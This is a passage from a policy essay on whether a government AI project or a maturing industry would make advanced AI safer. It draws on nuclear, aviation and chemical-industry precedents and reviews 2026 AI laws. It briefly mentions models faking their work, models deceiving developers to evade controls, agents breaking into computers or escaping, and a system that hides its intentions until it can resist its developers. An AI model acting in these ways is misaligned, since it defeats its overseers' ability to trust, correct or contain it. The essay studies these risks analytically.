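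The force doesn't build models, so it is not a government AI project, but its leaders are the sort of people who might run one. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), adding that being first would help the US deal with the other risks. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that he also rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. Today's company leaders have at least called for a slowdown, so on this evidence a government project under the present administration would start out less willing to stop than they are.

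### Whether a national project would race

A US project that began in this climate would almost certainly aim to beat China. Its managers could then defend any shortcut as necessary for national security, and anyone who objected might look disloyal. Governments also tend to see losing to a rival power as much worse than companies see losing to a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the leader takes more risk when there is more enmity between the competitors.

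The same model also supports a counterargument, because the leader's safety depends on its lead as well as on enmity. By Epoch's September scores, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points and the best Chinese developer by 5.2. If the US government merged the American developers, their nearest rival would be Chinese, and the lead would be six and a half times as large. In the model, the merged project would then be safer than today's leader unless enmity rose by an even larger factor. Enmity can't exceed 1 in the model, so such a rise is possible only if the companies' enmity towards one another is now below about 0.15.

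The calculation is crude, since the model's units are not Epoch's points, and a government would not have to use its lead to take precautions. Still, the calculation suggests that the effect of a national project depends heavily on when it starts. A merger in 2027 might give the United States a comfortable lead, but if China had caught up by 2040, a merger then would leave the project with no lead and a more hostile rival.

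A government project could also have more freedom to stop. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A company that owes more than $400 billion needs to keep selling its models, while a government can choose to absorb such a loss. Companies that agree to slow down together also risk antitrust suits, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed some over alleged coordination of this kind. A single public project could slow down without an agreement with other domestic developers.

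Another advantage of a government project is security, since a government can vet staff and guard buildings more strictly than most companies can. Protecting the best American model would make it easier to pause, because a pause would give China the lead if Chinese spies had already copied that model. This is an argument for starting a government project early, since spies could steal any model that companies build without such protection.

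Starting the project early would also mean setting its purpose while relations with China are poor. If the two governments came to trust each other more, or an accident frightened both, a project founded later might aim for safety from the beginning. That would favour longer timelines, but nobody can count on such a change, and a company might build dangerous AI before it came.

A single chain of command helps only if the person at the top is careful. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies, who can release a powerful model on their own judgement, with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear attack. She thinks it is dangerous in both cases to give one person so much responsibility. A national project would not remove that danger and might increase it by replacing several chief executives with one president.

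### Safety in the nuclear weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project took at least one remote but catastrophic risk seriously. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough energy to make others fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. His colleagues calculated that the hot gas would always lose more energy as radiation than these reactions released, so the fire would go out. Teller and two others set out the calculation in a report in August 1946, more than a year after the first test on 16 July 1945. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

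A small group made this judgement in secret, on behalf of everyone on Earth. They were right, but physicists in the same programme later made a serious mistake about a different reaction. On 1 March 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

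The project also continued after its original purpose was gone. Its scientists had feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, there was good evidence that Germany had no serious programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left as a result. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. If this is typical, an AI project that began as a race with China might not slow down once the race was won. Secrecy also did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union for long. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on its design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

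Los Alamos was much less careful with its everyday experiments than with the risk to the atmosphere. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working at night without a colleague when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core. The brick reflected neutrons back into the core and set off a burst of radiation that killed him 25 days later. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same core, with only a screwdriver to keep a gap between them, when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after this second accident.

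Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so wartime pressure does not explain them well. The accidents also show the limits of giving an organisation a single score for care, as in the worked example, because the same laboratory that checked whether it might destroy the world also let a man hold back a nuclear chain reaction with a screwdriver.

The Soviet record was worse. Hurrying to match the American bomb, managers of the Mayak plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river from 1949 to 1956, even though villagers downstream drank the water. On 29 September 1957, a tank of waste exploded after its cooling system failed. The government eventually moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area but did not admit the accident until 1989.

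Mayak is some evidence that authoritarian governments are more reckless, but democracies kept secrets too. Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire, and the government withheld the full inquiry report until 1988.

The atomic bomb programmes can't show whether a government would be more careful with AI than a company. No private company raced to build a bomb, so there is no comparison. The few national programmes also weren't independent of one another, since the Soviet one copied an American design and raced to catch up. And if the calculation that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the failure, so the historical record may make such gambles look safer than they were.

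Secrecy distorts the record further. Officials had reason to hide accidents, but they may also have kept quiet about dangerous experiments that somebody cancelled in time. Outsiders would have the same trouble judging the safety of a secret AI project. They would have even less evidence to grade than they now have for DeepSeek, and might learn of a serious accident only decades later.

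## Whether safety practice improves as an industry matures

The second reply to the argument against longer timelines is that AI developers in general could become more careful over time. Other industries offer a precedent, since flying and nuclear power are much safer than they were fifty years ago and chemical plants are much cleaner. But several of the reasons those industries improved barely apply to AI yet.

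### Commercial aviation

In 1959, around the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. By 1969 they had fewer than five. Flying kept getting safer for decades. A study described by MIT News put a passenger's risk of death at 1 in 350,000 boardings for 1968–77, 1 in 7.9 million for 2008–17 and 1 in 13.7 million for 2018–22. Over that period, the risk halved about every nine years.

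Accident investigation is one reason flying has become safer. Investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer recover the flight recorders and publish what went wrong, and regulators can then make every airline fix the same fault. Better aircraft are another reason, and Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits the technology introduced with each new generation. Airbus has an interest in this explanation because it sells aircraft, but the explanation is probably right.

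A product can become safer without the company becoming more careful, though. An airline that buys new jets to save fuel also gets better warning systems, without sacrificing anything for safety. AI could become safer in the same way if researchers found cheap and reliable methods of controlling it, and who led the industry would matter less.

Airlines have become safer over more than sixty years of jet travel, but some are still safer than others. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports an average of 1.27 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2021–25, and 0.80 for its own members, which must pass a safety audit. The audit probably explains only part of the difference, since members may also fly newer aircraft to better airports. But if airlines still differ this much, AI developers may also differ a good deal in safety in 2045.

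### Nuclear inspection after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but it badly damaged public trust, and companies cancelled about 100 planned plants over the following years. Nuclear operators responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

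INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, tough language and pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons it works. The grades are confidential, but they affect what a plant pays for insurance. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new managers or a shutdown. Some operators resisted during the first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave INPO more authority.

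*Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) compares a typical nuclear plant of the 1980s with a typical plant thirty years after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. Radiation exposure fell by five-sixths, and output rose from 63% of capacity to 91%.

These impressive figures don't isolate INPO's effect. Every operator belonged, so there was no comparison group, and federal regulators tightened their own rules after the accident. Wallace was also a former nuclear executive. A plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity, so much of this safety work paid for itself, which may not be true of extra months of testing before an AI release.

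Nuclear plant operators had an unusual reason to care about one another's mistakes. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they all have to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it led the industry to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Carter had also recommended such a body, so the shared liability probably wasn't the only cause.

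### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Chemical companies had a much worse disaster to respond to after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

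Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on how much a company could pollute. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check. By the late 1990s, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than non-members. They collected emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of business, and scored the plant on the difference between its actual and predicted emissions.

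On average, the companies that joined polluted more than this estimate. In the main analysis, they then improved more slowly than the companies that stayed out. The difference disappeared in a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself, but that analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Neither analysis showed any benefit from membership. Yet the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the total alone could have made Responsible Care appear to be working.

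Later studies of the programme found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership raised pollution from members' plants by 15.9%. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. When the study instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants a year.

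These findings are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If that explains the difference, AI companies will voluntarily fix the failures that lose them customers, such as models that fake their work, and do less about dangers that affect everyone.

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get certificates from outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. These results are discouraging for the White House accord, which relies on auditors hired by the companies.

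Andrew King's later research was more favourable to Responsible Care. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he and his colleagues found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. They also found that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming the public. A joint safety scheme could similarly calm the public about AI and raise AI companies' share prices, whether or not it reduced the danger.

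King and Lenox thought INPO had worked better partly because the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, and partly because a federal regulator backed it. INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can shut one down for being unsafe.

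### NASA and Boeing

Mature organisations can also become less careful. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its rubber seals. It then reorganised its safety work, but lost Columbia in a similar way in 2003.

A piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers by then saw it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted images of the wing while it was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and criticised the pressure to keep to a launch schedule.

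The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, described how people see a warning sign so often without disaster that they stop treating it as one. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. AI developers could easily do the same. A company that has released twenty models despite worrying test results may take the next worrying result less seriously.

Boeing had less excuse, since building airliners was an established and strictly regulated business. It launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had started selling a more efficient rival. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

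Competition and customers encouraged the shortcuts. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present the aircraft as little changed. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. In a 2016 company survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

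Both crashes happened in 2018–22, the safest period in the study that MIT News describes. So the industry as a whole kept getting safer while one of its two largest manufacturers became less careful. Boeing's lapse mainly endangered people who flew on the MAX, but a similar lapse at the leading AI company might endanger everyone, no matter how careful the average developer had become.

### Which of these pressures AI companies face

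| Pressure | How it worked in older industries | In AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes | Partly: outsiders have reviewed some companies' systems by agreement, but no US agency has this as its main job |
| Liability | Nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident | Partly: people can sue a developer, but developers don't pay for one another's accidents |
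| Inspection | INPO sends teams to every plant | Beginning: evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation |
| Sanctions | Regulators can ground an aircraft or close a reactor | Strong powers in the EU, small fines in US states |
| Customers who can see safety | Airlines and passengers hear about every major crash | For everyday faults, but hardly at all for catastrophic risks |

Liability is likely to be weakest against the largest dangers. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way gains nothing from making a disaster smaller. An arrangement like the Price-Anderson Act, which makes nuclear operators share the cost of one another's large accidents, would help somewhat, because OpenAI would have a financial reason to worry about xAI's precautions. Lawmakers could also require developers to buy liability insurance, and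 insurers would then want to inspect their safety practices.

Congress has not yet filled these gaps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), describes a business group's proposals for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the use of catastrophically risky models. It also covers a new caucus of more than two dozen House members who plan to assess the causes of AI incidents through contacts in industry and government. This would give them much less access to evidence than crash investigators, who can examine the wreckage.

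### Duties to publish and duties to be safe

Written safety policies have spread quickly. Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only leading developers with published safety frameworks. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the summit, and four more joined later. METR counts twelve developers with frameworks, so nine are newcomers, any of which could succeed today's leaders. Meta's safety grade improved in July 2026, partly because of a more detailed framework. This is some of the best evidence that the companies behind the leaders can catch up, although so far the newcomers have mostly caught up in their written policies.

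Governments have since turned parts of this practice into law.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must publish or report | What else they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | A summary of training data; serious incidents, to regulators | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and secure them |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework; critical incidents within 15 days | Follow the framework and protect whistleblowers |
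| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework; critical incidents within 72 hours | Follow the framework |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California | Undergo independent audits |

The American laws mainly require developers to publish information. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and decides whether to release a model, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which could reveal dangers long before a release. But, as with the Seoul commitments, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, so it can comply by following a weak framework. Independent audits don't fix this if the auditors only check whether a company follows its own rules.

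New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she and the legislature agreed to bring it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

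The EU comes closest to imposing a duty to be safe. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include loss of control and help with weapons. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum for a violation. But the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

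The compute thresholds may leave out some of the companies people worry about most. New York's law covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, while the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Epoch roughly estimates that the first version of DeepSeek V4 Pro took slightly less than 10^25. A follower that learns to match the leaders with less compute could therefore avoid the rules, unless regulators lower the thresholds or, as the EU can, designate a model individually.

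New York may also miss useful warnings. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the state's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not meet either condition. Aviation has learned a great deal from near misses, which pilots have been able to report confidentially to NASA since 1976.

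### Whether the rules will last

Rules can get weaker over time. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect and while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing to block it. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a Republican bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

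The federal government could also override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants it to set a federal minimum that states can exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require developers to disclose how they use AI to build better AI and submit this work to audits.

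Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a stricter law. But they will have 56 of 100 senators, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it and opposes a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

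Over ten or twenty years, AI safety law will probably go through several such reversals. A serious accident could make it much stricter. Fear of losing to China could loosen it, as could a long period without accidents, since voters and lawmakers may then see the precautions as unnecessary.

### A higher minimum

Even a strong law might raise the standards of the least careful developers without keeping the most careful ones above the legal minimum. Meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee safety, since the 737 MAX passed certification before its two fatal crashes. Once the law defines what is adequate, a chief executive may find it harder to justify further safety spending to shareholders. On the other hand, a careful company loses less of its lead by taking precautions if its rivals have to take them too.

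In the earlier worked example, a ten-year delay lowers expected care from 2.3 to 1.70. If a law raises the successors' score from 0.8 to 1.5 and the present leaders stay at 2.3, expected care after ten years is 1.98, so the law prevents nearly half the loss. But if the present leaders fall to 1.5, expected care is also 1.5, which is lower than without the law. The law raises expected care only if the present leaders stay above about 1.8.

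If the risk depends on the least careful developer able to build a dangerous system, the same law is good because it raises that developer's level of care from 0.8 to 1.5, whatever the leaders do. A legal minimum is therefore most valuable in a close race, because a leader's extra care protects people least then.

Regulation could also affect who leads. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued in the debate Keith reported that inconsistent state laws would be especially expensive for smaller businesses. If so, those laws would help today's leaders stay ahead. The effect is probably small for now, because New York's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company that could take the lead could easily pay for compliance staff.

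### Learning before a catastrophe

Airlines operate nearly 40 million flights a year. At IATA's average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, even this very safe industry has about seven fatal accidents a year. Each is terrible for the people involved, but the industry survives and can correct the fault. If the first AI catastrophe killed most people or left a hostile system in control, nobody could correct the fault that caused it.

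Three Mile Island is a more hopeful precedent. The nuclear industry reformed after that accident, which killed nobody, while the chemical industry responded to thousands of deaths at Bhopal with a code that had no penalties. Mass deaths are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an industry to improve. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 could lead to similar reforms if companies and governments respond well.

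But small accidents teach people about large ones only if the two have similar causes. Weak security that lets an agent into another company's computers today could let a more capable agent escape later, so fixing it is useful preparation. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist its developers would give no such warning, so they would have to find the problem through research and testing.

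How much a delay helps depends partly on why dangerous AI takes longer to arrive. If progress is slow and steady, developers could spend years running similar systems and learning from their faults, as airlines did with the early jets. If present methods stall and someone discovers a much more powerful one in 2044, much of that experience may not apply. Developers would then have a new technology and very little record of how it fails, roughly as airlines did in 1959.
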